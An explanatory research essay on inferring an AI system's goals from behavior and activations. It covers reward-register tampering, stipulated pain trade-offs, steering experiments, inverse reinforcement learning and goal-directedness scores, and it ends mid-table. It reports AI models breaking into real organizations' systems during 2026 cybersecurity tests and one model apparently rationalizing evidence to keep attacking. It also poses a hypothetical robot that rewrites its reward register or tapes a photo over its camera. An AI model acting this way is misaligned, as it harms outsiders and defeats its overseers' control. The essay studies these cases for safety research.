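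$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D_t.$$

The animal can't change $D_0$, so it can raise its total only by lowering its later drives. Without discounting, the total would depend only on the first and last drives, and an animal could freeze for hours without lowering its total, as long as it warmed up in the end.

The equation also shows that we can't tell from an animal's behavior whether it values relief (a reduction in the drive) or comfort (a low drive). Rewards for the two differ only by potential shaping and a change of scale, so they have the same optimal policies.

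Animals also respond to disturbances before they happen. Ethanol injections lower body temperature, but in one experiment a cue came before each injection, and the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. A rival theory explains such responses as reflexes. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold, which would be harder to explain as a reflex.

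Another experiment complicates the claim that thirsty animals want water in their bodies. The animals first learned to peck a green key for a drink. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water, by mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. Only the first group learned to use the yellow key, although both routes quenched thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that animals estimate from taste how much an outcome will help them, and learn from that estimate. This would also explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. The robot's problem with its camera therefore also arises inside the body, because an animal has to sense its internal state and can get it wrong.

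### What a system learns from and what it aims at

What a system pursues can differ from the quantity that shaped what it learned to pursue. We can call the first its *target state* and the second its *success metric*. For example, a child who has enjoyed ice cream may want more ice cream without wanting the brain signal that made the child like it.

The cleaning robot's reward register may likewise have been only a success metric. Training with it may have produced a robot that aims at clean floors, and the register may no longer affect the robot. A high reading is the robot's target only if the robot chooses actions for their effect on the register. The clearest sign of this would be if the robot learned that it could write to its own memory, used that to set a high reading, and then protected the reading while crumbs piled up on the floor.

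A system that keeps learning is harder to classify because training on its success metric keeps changing its targets. If we gave a robot trained on a register's readings write access to that register, it might discover by accident that it can raise the reading directly. Further training could then make it want high readings, in which case the experiment would have created the goal it was meant to detect.

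### "It did what satisfied it"

Suppose the robot stops halfway through the office, and someone explains that its urge to sweep was satisfied. If the robot had finished the job, the same person could have said that the urge lasted longer. Without some way to measure the urge, this kind of explanation fits anything the robot does. It is Shah's construction with utility assigned to the robot's internal states.

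Keramati and Gutkin see a similar circularity in theories of conditioning, which hold that animals seek reward and sometimes define reward as whatever animals seek. They avoid it by defining reward in terms of physiological stability. A scientist can observe this stability, for example by taking an animal's temperature, without assuming any theory of why the animal moved toward a stove.

Besides measuring the internal variable, we need a way to change it while leaving the rest of the world alone. In an ordinary office, the register rises whenever the floor gets clean, so even a perfect record of its readings can't show which of the two the robot wants. If engineers lock the register at its highest value and the robot knows this, a robot that wants a high reading has no further reason to sweep, while one that wants a clean floor will keep sweeping.

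### Stipulated pain and pleasure

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked nine language models to play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The stated goal was to maximize points, and all nine always picked 3. The researchers then added that picking 3 would cause "a momentary feeling of pain", or that picking 2 would bring pleasure, and varied the intensity. They ran each prompt 50 times.

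Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) made a trade-off in at least one version of the game. They mostly maximized points until the pain or pleasure passed some threshold, and then mostly gave up a point. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity.

Keeling and colleagues varied only the phrase describing pain in the prompt, and did not cause or measure any pain. Some models seem to have misread the phrase. For example, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues accept that a model may represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by it.

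Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain and pleasure with things that could really happen to a model, such as deletion, shutdown, reduced computing power or free time. They tested eight models on six kinds of consequence. They found no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations and judged only five coherent, though their introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found more agreement when they compared what models said they preferred with what the models did in a virtual environment. The two were reliably correlated, though more strongly in some models than in others, and perturbations changed the responses.

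These tests also don't show whether a model's choices are about the world or about its own internal states. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes actions that respond to pain by changing something in the world, such as letting go of a hot pan, from actions aimed at the experience itself, such as taking a painkiller. Ren and colleagues (2026) gave models a button that ended the conversation, and models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy. A model that presses the button might want to end the conversation or its own reaction to it. Williams found that none of three prominent studies from 2026, including the one by Ren and colleagues, had tested for actions aimed at the experience itself.

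### Changing the state directly

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, came closer by setting an internal state themselves. They used *steering*, which adds a chosen vector to a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. To get the vector, they took a model's average activations on passages about states such as contentment and relief, and subtracted its average on passages about states such as distress and dread.

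In Berg and Kaiser's strictest experiment, a model first wrote short descriptions of visits to two meaningless "zones", with no steering. It then reprocessed the same text with steering switched on only during the passages about one zone. Finally, with steering off, it chose which zone to continue in. The words were identical in every condition, so only the model's stored intermediate results could affect its choice. In five of seven models, more positive steering made the model favor the steered zone more. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in those five, so steering wasn't just making one name more likely.

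This experiment meets both conditions above, but the preference it reveals seems to be about the zones. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. In the three models they tested, steering during her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had, with ratios from 0.99 to 1.08. It also changed the model's predictions about a third person who had never been to either zone. The internal state had made one zone seem better than the other, as a good mood might, but it was not what the model wanted.

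They also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool that canceled the steering. The table shows how often the model used it.

| Steering | Share of turns on which the model canceled it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | about 35% |
| Negative, half strength | about 21% |
| Random direction | about 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

This looks much more like taking a painkiller. But the model didn't seek out positive steering. It tried the tool that applied it in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when no steering had been imposed, and that difference could easily be chance. The cancellations also have other possible explanations. The steering was active when the model decided to cancel it, so it may have made words like "reset" more likely. The model could also read its own gloomy output, and may have cancelled the steering to improve its writing. Having the model choose, with the steering off,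 whether to have it on for a later task that produces no visible text would avoid both problems.

### Reading a goal from activations

Researchers can also look inside a system for evidence of goals about the outside world. They usually use a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies a vector of activations $a$ by a vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and predicts yes if $w \cdot a + b$ is positive. To decode the cleaning robot's goal, we could record its activations on trips to the kitchen and the storeroom, fit $w$ and $b$ to distinguish the two destinations, and test whether the probe predicts the destination of new trips before the robot sets off.

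The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 that interpretability research should describe AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that the floor is clean or wanting it to be. He challenged researchers to do "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. A typical probe isn't enough for this, because detecting "the floor is clean" doesn't show whether the system believes it, wants it, fears it or is merely considering it.

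A probe that detects an attitude also doesn't show whose attitude it is. A robot that works beside a human cleaner may need to track what the human wants, and a probe could pick that up instead of what the robot wants. Williams reports a case of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found activation patterns for 171 emotions in the model, which used the same patterns for its own character, the user and people in stories.

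A probe may also detect information that has little effect on what the system does. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, fitted a probe to Gemma-2-9B's internal activations as it played Keeling and colleagues' game. The probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the earliest layers. This is unsurprising, because the prompts contained the words "pain" and "pleasure", and the researchers scored the probe on the same prompts they had fitted it to. A method that only counted words scored 0.741, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

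Bianco and Shiller then steered the model along the direction that separates pleasure from pain. The log odds of picking 2 over 3 were 1.25 without steering. The strongest steering raised them to 2.19 in one direction and lowered them to −0.31 in the other, while weak steering barely changed them. Replacing the activations at one site with the average for pain prompts or for pleasure prompts had no effect. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because pain attached to 3 and pleasure attached to 2 both favor picking 2, so a model that used both could respond the same way to either average.

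*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction with a clearer effect. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the tasks that Gemma-3-27B chose, and steering along the probe's direction controlled which of two tasks the model picked. But Williams points out that removing this direction left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, so it can't be their only cause. Steering had no effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

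A large effect on behavior doesn't establish that an activation pattern encodes a goal. To check their equipment, Bianco and Shiller steered along the direction that the output layer uses to tell "2" from "3". This raised the log odds by about 50, but only because it directly increased the output "2". If an activation pattern encodes the robot's goal of reaching the storeroom, changing the destination it encodes should do more than make the robot turn left: the robot should head for the new destination from any starting point and find another way when a door is locked.

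In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure based on how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it optimizes a given utility function. They suggest that MEG could be applied in future work to utility functions that take a network's hidden states, meaning its internal activations, as input. This would combine internal and behavioral evidence.

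Taken literally, a utility function defined over an agent's internal states describes a preference about those states, even if we only meant to use them as evidence of a preference about the world. Suppose a robot's actions fit a utility function that is high whenever its "floor is clean" activation is high. The robot may want a clean floor or just want to believe that the floor is clean. We could find out which by letting it set the activation directly.

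The proposal could also become vacuous. Shah's construction gives every deterministic policy the highest possible MEG, so MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's own actions from the variables that utility depends on. Excluding actions is harder with hidden states, because a language model reads its own output as it goes, so its later activations contain information about what it did. To keep the proposal from becoming vacuous, researchers would have to pick a few internal variables before looking at the behavior, or penalize complicated utility functions.

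## Can goals be told apart from beliefs and mistakes?

A system's behavior depends on its goal, its beliefs and how it makes decisions. Suppose the robot drives past some crumbs under a desk every morning. It may not care about that patch of floor. It may want the whole floor clean but mistake the crumbs for a pattern in the carpet. Or it may want a clean floor and know about the crumbs, but plan its route so badly that its battery runs out before it comes back for them. Choosing a domain settles only what the goal can be about, so an observer who has decided that the robot cares about the floor still has to work out what it believes and how it makes decisions.

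Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that if you know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, you can often predict the third. We usually know roughly what animals want, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses in most situations. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so observers have to guess both the goal and the beliefs. A model's beliefs can also change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case an evaluator who scored "I am Qwen" as a lie would be wrong.

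### One set of bets, two explanations

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer beliefs and goals together. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses lotteries whose probabilities everyone knows. Savage's theorem uses bets on uncertain events, such as horse races, where each person has their own probabilities. If someone's choices between such bets satisfy his axioms, they maximize

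$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $f(s)$ is the outcome of bet $f$ in state $s$. The theorem gives a single probability distribution $P$, and a utility function $u$ that is unique up to its scale and zero point.

But $P$ is unique only if an outcome has the same utility in every state. If utility can depend on the state, we can infer only the products $P(s)\,u(s,x)$ from the choices. Doubling every utility in one state and halving that state's probability relative to the others then leaves every choice unchanged.

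Suppose something spilled overnight in either the kitchen or the storeroom, and the robot has to choose a route before it knows which. The table shows how many dirty squares each route would clean, and the route's expected utility under two explanations of the robot's behavior. Under the first, the robot thinks the two rooms are equally likely and values every cleaned square at 1. Under the second, it gives the kitchen a probability of only 1/3, but values each cleaned square at 2 if the spill was there.

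| Route | Spill in kitchen | Spill in storeroom | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Storeroom only | 0 | 8 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Both, in a hurry | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |

Every number in the last column is 4/3 of the number before it, so both explanations rank these routes, and any others, in the same order.

More evidence about the spill won't separate the two explanations. If the robot hears dripping from the kitchen, it raises its odds of a kitchen spill by the same factor under both explanations, so they still predict the same choices. Their predictions differ if the robot learns that a fair coin decided where the spill would be. It would then still prefer the storeroom route to the kitchen route by 4 to 3 under the first explanation, but would prefer the kitchen route by 6 to 4 under the second. To use this test, the observer has to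 assume that the robot believes the coin is fair.

Savage's theorem selects the first explanation because it assumes that a clean square is equally valuable wherever the spill was. That assumption can be false. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he would rather have a bet that pays $100 if she survives than one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, because money would mean little to him without her. Someone who applied Savage's theorem would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably survive. We could describe the prize as "$100 with his wife alive", but the theorem requires bets that can pay any outcome in any state, and no bet can pay that outcome if she dies.

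An observer can try to remove one unknown with a language model by stating the payoffs in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 prompts per case, asking for a probability in some and a decision in others, given a probability threshold, the penalty for each kind of error, or betting odds. They used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief in each case, as a single number, and used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

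This is good evidence that capable models answer as if they had one belief per case. But the method uses the model's stated probabilities to set the scale of that belief. If a prompt tells a model to act above 33% and it acts only above 40%, the model may be more cautious than the prompt asked, or its stated probabilities may be too high. The method also works best when the model adopts the payoffs in the prompt, which it might not do if it had its own stake in the outcome.

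### Planners and rewards

A second problem is that behavior also depends on how the agent decides. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent this with a *planner*, a rule $p$ that turns any reward function $R$ into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes the agent's skill and all its biases and blind spots. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly can't infer the reward function from it alone, because a planner that always outputs $\pi$ would produce that policy from any reward function.

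Here are five explanations of the robot that sweeps the open floor and leaves the crumbs under the desk:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Clean floor | seeks reward, but overlooks anything under furniture |
| Dirty floor | avoids reward, but overlooks anything under furniture |
| Zero for everything | follows the policy whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action the policy prescribes | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
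| −1 for each action the policy prescribes | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three explanations *degenerate*. The reward of 1 for each prescribed action is the same as Shah's $U$. Watching the robot in more offices doesn't help us choose among the five explanations, because each can cover every office.

Fernandez dealt with the twitching robot by looking for the shortest program that predicts its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same measure of simplicity and show that it doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. A program for any pair that fits can also produce the policy with little extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, because a program that outputs the policy needs just a few more lines to add "and the reward is zero". Reversing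 the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes little extra code. Describing a robot as wanting to clean and being good at it is therefore about as simple as describing it as wanting a mess and being hopeless at making one.

They prove this for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. They only conjecture that the explanation we would consider sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this by arguing that a sensible explanation has to specify which habits are biases. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for chocolate. A record of their purchases shows the effect, but not that it is a mistake.

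This argument for the conjecture is weak, because an explanation can contain more information than a record and still be the shortest way to produce it. For example, the laws of physics and the universe's starting conditions produce the record of events, but the laws also determine what would have happened from a different start, which the record doesn't show. If people pursue goals with imperfect planning, a description of the goals and the planning might be the shortest program for their behavior. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since they have to produce the policy first. But the difference might be only a few lines of code, and a different programming language could reverse it.

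The five explanations all give the same policy, so the choice between them makes no difference to an observer who only wants to predict the robot. It matters when someone changes the planner or acts on the reward. A robot that wants a clean floor should start sweeping under furniture once engineers teach it to look there, but a robot that follows its policy whatever the reward won't change. An assistant trying to help the robot will spread dirt around if it settles on the second explanation.

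Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. People seem to share such assumptions about each other. For some machines, knowing how they work can serve the same purpose. We can read a chess program's search procedure in its source code and rule out that it is trying to lose and failing, but programmers don't write such a procedure into a language model.

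### How much a wrong behavioral model matters

Most researchers assume a *behavioral model*, a fixed link between goal and action such as perfect or noisy optimization. Skalse and Abate point out that real people discount the future in ways the standard models leave out, and that they often avoid risk. A complete model would have to answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, so every usable model is wrong to some extent.

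Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the behavioral model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the robot is a noisy optimizer with $\lambda = 1$ that chooses between sweeping and waiting, with no later consequences. If it sweeps 99.99% of the time, sweeping is worth $\log 9999$, or about 9.2, more to it than waiting. But if its motor fails to start on one morning in a hundred and the observer doesn't know this, the robot appears to sweep about 99% of the time, and the observer infers a difference of only about 4.6. The inferred difference can never exceed $\log 99$, also about 4.6, however much the robot values sweeping, so an unnoticed fault in 1% of cases can cause an arbitrarily large error.

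An observer with a wrong model can also infer the reverse of a true preference. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers observers who are wrong about which options were available. If the storeroom is locked, a robot that would rather clean there will clean the kitchen, and an observer who thinks both rooms are open will infer that it prefers the kitchen. In the paper's most extreme case, the choice is the worst under the true reward among the options the observer thinks were available, so the observer's beliefs shift strongly toward the opposite reward.

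*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated several kinds of irrational agent. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one case, a short-sighted agent took a small nearby reward because it couldn't see a larger one farther away. An observer who assumed the agent was optimizing noisily would conclude that the two rewards were about the same size.

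Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they choose these biases to do the most damage. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models lead to better inferences. Those assumptions may not suit AI systems. If training has pushed a system to look as though it has a particular goal, its departures from the assumed model may be exactly the ones that mislead an observer.

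### Choices between partial trajectories

Some choices can separate goals from beliefs even when the beliefs are wrong. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a person who compares short clips of a robot moving around a grid and wants it to reach a treasure quickly, so each step has a reward of −1. Clip A takes one step and ends at the left edge. Clip B takes two steps and ends somewhere else. If only the steps in the clips mattered, everyone would choose A because it is shorter. But someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end may choose B. A person will choose A if they think the grid wraps around, so that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right near the treasure.

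Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*,

$$r(s_0,a_0) + r(s_1,a_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1}) + V(s_T),$$

where $V(s_T)$ is how much further reward the person expects after the clip ends. This estimate doesn't have to be accurate. When two clips end in the same state, $V$ is the same for both, so the person's choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Once the observer knows those, choices between clips with different endings reveal $V$, and so something about the person's beliefs.

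An older method, which scores each step by how far it falls short of the best available action, gives the wrong goal when the person is mistaken about the world. Suppose the person believes the grid wraps around, but the observer knows it doesn't. Using the older method, the observer will conclude from a choice of A that the person likes the left edge. With the bootstrapped return, the observer attributes the choice to a high $V$ at the edge and infers the right reward. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, this worked even when people's beliefs about the environment were wrong.

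They prove that it works in general under two conditions. Some reward function must describe the person's long-run preferences, and the person must judge each clip by imagining how it would continue. They also assume that the person expects any clip's effects to fade with time. Then any pair $(r, V)$ that fits all the person's choices between clips has the right $r$ for the long run.

The theorem doesn't separate the person's beliefs about the grid from their expectations about what the robot will do there, because $V$ combines the two and the choices don't reveal how much each contributes. The observer also needs clips with different starting points. If every clip started from the same square of this grid, the observer would again be unable to detect potential shaping, as can happen even when the observer knows all the beliefs.

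### A known goal and an unpredictable choice

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer could predict about an AI system in a new environment under much more favorable assumptions. The observer knows what the system is trying to maximize and has seen the results of every decision in the old environment. The system always makes the decision it expects to be best. It is also *grounded*, meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the old environment.

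In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments with the goal of helping as many patients as possible recover. The table divides all the patients by blood pressure and result.

| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure, recover | 20% | 40% |
| Good blood pressure, don't recover | 20% | 0% |
| Poor blood pressure, recover | 20% | 20% |
| Poor blood pressure, don't recover | 40% | 40% |

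Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Then the hospital starts giving everyone a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Treatment 1 may no longer be the better choice, even though every patient with good blood pressure who took it was cured. Some unrecorded factor, such as fitness, may explain both why those patients had good blood pressure and why the treatment worked for them.

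Among the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure, treatment 1 cures more people than treatment 0, and the difference equals 20% of all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI may expect treatment 1 to cure all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse, so its expected overall advantage for treatment 1 could be anywhere from $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$ to $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$. Treatment 0's advantage is the negative of this, so it could be as low as $-0.8$. Since either treatment could be worse than the other, the observer can't rule out either one.

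Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the patients that agree on everything in the table. With the second drug, treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and treatment 0 cures 20% in one model, while treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80% in the other. The AI's past behavior can't show which model it has learned. In this example, the observer could rule out a treatment only if its known disadvantage were greater than the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes.

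Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder:

| What the observer assumes | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and wants patients to recover | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It is grounded, but wants something that accompanies recovery at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
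| It is grounded, but its goal could be anything | −1 | −1 |

Since −1 is the lowest possible value, past behavior gives no information in the last case. Data from more environments can narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, even when the goal is known.

### The 2026 incidents

Doubts about what an AI system believed also affect how we interpret its real misconduct. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic's first explanation was that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. If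 so, the incidents would be evidence of a false belief, and we could infer little from them about Claude's goals.

Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, when it also disclosed a fourth incident. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. In the meantime, it had edited the evidence the models could see and rerun them from various points in the original transcripts.

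| Model | What it concluded during the test | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | the target was a real company, but part of the exercise | it attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized this |
| An internal research model | it was on a copy of the internet; it stopped when it realized this was wrong | it usually kept attacking |
| Claude Mythos 5 | it was in a simulation | clearer signs of reality made little difference; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |

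Opus 4.7's behavior depended on what it believed about permission, so a false belief explains much of it, although the model almost never checked that belief. Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Let $b$ be the value it puts on finishing its task, $h$ how bad it considers harm to outsiders, and $q$ the probability it gives to the target being real. In the simplest account, it attacks when $b > qh$. A model with $q = 10\%$ and $h = 5b$ attacks, and so does one with $q = 40\%$ and $h = 1.25b$. As with the spill, the attack shows only that the product $qh$ is less than $b$. The first model would stop once $q$ passed 20%, and the second once it passed 80%. Clearer evidence that the target is real should raise $q$, but the observer doesn't know by how much, so it's hard to tell which kind of model kept going.

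Anthropic looked for other evidence of what Mythos 5 believed. It showed separate copies of the model individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, and they were much more likely than the original to recognize signs of a real system. Analyses of the model's activations weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed. Both findings point to a higher $q$, and so to less concern about harm. But the copies, unlike the original, had no task to finish. Anthropic thinks the original model's reasoning was biased, and that it interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. If so, $q$ depends partly on $b$, and we can't treat the belief and the goal as separate quantities.

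Mythos 5 eventually stopped, but that doesn't prove it cared about outsiders. Its task was to find a piece of information hidden inside the exercise, so once it was certain that the target was real, it also had less reason to expect to find the information there. Anthropic found no evidence in any of the four incidents that the models had goals beyond the task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described a separate July incident in its *Incident Report*. Its test deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 122 attempts, the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people, though it knows of no harm that resulted. In its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

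Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated exercise based on its own incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models may care more about outsiders, but the exercise can't show this because they took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time. Telling them that the target was real might not help, because they could take the statement as part of the scenario. Smith and colleagues' work with Gemini suggests that some prompts change a model's beliefs and others only get it to play along.

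A better test would measure the model's beliefs separately. Following Smolin and Wilder, testers could use the same run to give the model several harmless decisions whose best answers depend on whether the target is real. If the model's answers fitted a high $q$ and it attacked anyway, a mistaken belief would be a much less plausible explanation for the attack.

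## How do measures of goal-directedness depend on the chosen variables?

The methods so far assume that the system has a goal and try to identify it. An observer may also want to know how strongly the behavior suggests that the system is pursuing a particular goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MEG, proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, quantifies how much it helps.

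### Computing the score

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid. There is cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse notices which and moves one way or the other. To compute MEG, an observer takes five steps:

1. Draw a causal model, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese.
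2. Choose the *decision variables*, which are the supposed choices. Here there is one, the move.
3. Choose the *target variables*, which are what the goal might be about, and a utility function on them. Let getting the cheese be worth 1 and missing it −1.
4. Work out what an agent with this utility function would do at each level of skill. For each average utility it could achieve, take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the goal and the skill.
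5. Find the skill level that best predicts the actual behavior, and subtract the accuracy of random guessing.

In a Markov decision process, the policies in step 4 are those of a noisy optimizer, with skill $\beta = 1/\lambda$. If $\pi_\beta$ is the policy at skill $\beta$ and $k_D$ is the number of options at decision $D$, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \Big(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \text{what the agent sees}) - \log \tfrac{1}{k_D}\Big)\Big].$$

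Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which makes the odds of going to the cheese $2 : \tfrac12$, or 4 to 1. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\log\tfrac12 = -0.69$ for guessing, so the score is 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best $\beta$ is infinite and the score is $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

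We can read these scores as evidence. If the mouse gets the cheese in eight trials out of ten, that record is about seven times more probable under the 80% policy than under coin-flipping. If it gets the cheese in all ten, the record is 1,024 times more probable under a policy of always going to the cheese than under coin-flipping.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

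### One mouse, several targets

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, they can take the highest score that any utility function on the target variables achieves. The result depends heavily on what those variables are:

| Mouse | Target: getting the cheese | Target: the side it ends up on | Target: its move, together with the cheese's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
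| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who records only where the mouse ends up finds no goal-directedness in the first mouse's behavior, because it ends up on each side equally often. A low score may therefore just mean that nobody measured what the system cares about. With the last target, every deterministic mouse gets the maximum score, by Shah's construction. This is why MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model with respect to the text it writes would reveal little.

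Target variables can include things the agent doesn't control. Suppose someone tells a robot each morning to clean either the kitchen or the storeroom, with equal probability, and the robot always obeys. It scores 0 for goal-directedness if the only target variable is the room it cleans, but 0.69 if the targets also include the instruction.

### Why earlier links in a chain score higher

Let $S$ and $T$ be two sets of target variables. Suppose that once we know $S$, the agent's decisions tell us nothing more about $T$. MacDermott and colleagues prove that then

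$$\text{MEG}_T \le \text{MEG}_S.$$

To prove this, we can turn any utility function $u_T$ on $T$ into one on $S$ by giving each value of $S$ the average utility it leads to, $u_S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\,u_T(t)$. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so a goal about $S$ can produce any noisy policy that a goal about $T$ can.

They call $S$ a *pseudo-terminal* goal because the agent may want it only as a means but looks as if it wants it for its own sake. They consider this useful because an observer looking for signs of a goal about next week can look at tomorrow instead. But it is a problem for someone choosing between the cleaning robot's four possible goals. In an ordinary office, sweeping affects the register only through the camera image, and the image only through the floor. The score for the floor is therefore at least as high as the score for the image,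 which is at least as high as the score for the register, whatever the robot wants.

The difference can be large. Suppose the robot can leave the floor dirty, swept or polished, and the register shows 1 if the floor is swept or polished. A robot that only wants the register to show 1, but happens to always sweep, scores $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ for the register, because that goal doesn't predict whether it will sweep or polish. It scores $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for the floor, because a preference for swept floors predicts its choice exactly.

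The theorem no longer applies when the robot can change the image without changing the floor. Suppose there is tape in the office on half of mornings, and the robot can sweep, wait, or try to tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. It tapes up the photograph when there is tape and sweeps when there isn't. Its goal-directedness score is then 0.75 for the image and 0.06 for the floor.

### CliffWorld

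MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth 10 per step, the cliff −10, and every other square −1. In one experiment they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, and scored the optimal policy for each version:

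| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Best score found for a utility function on squares |
|---|---|---|
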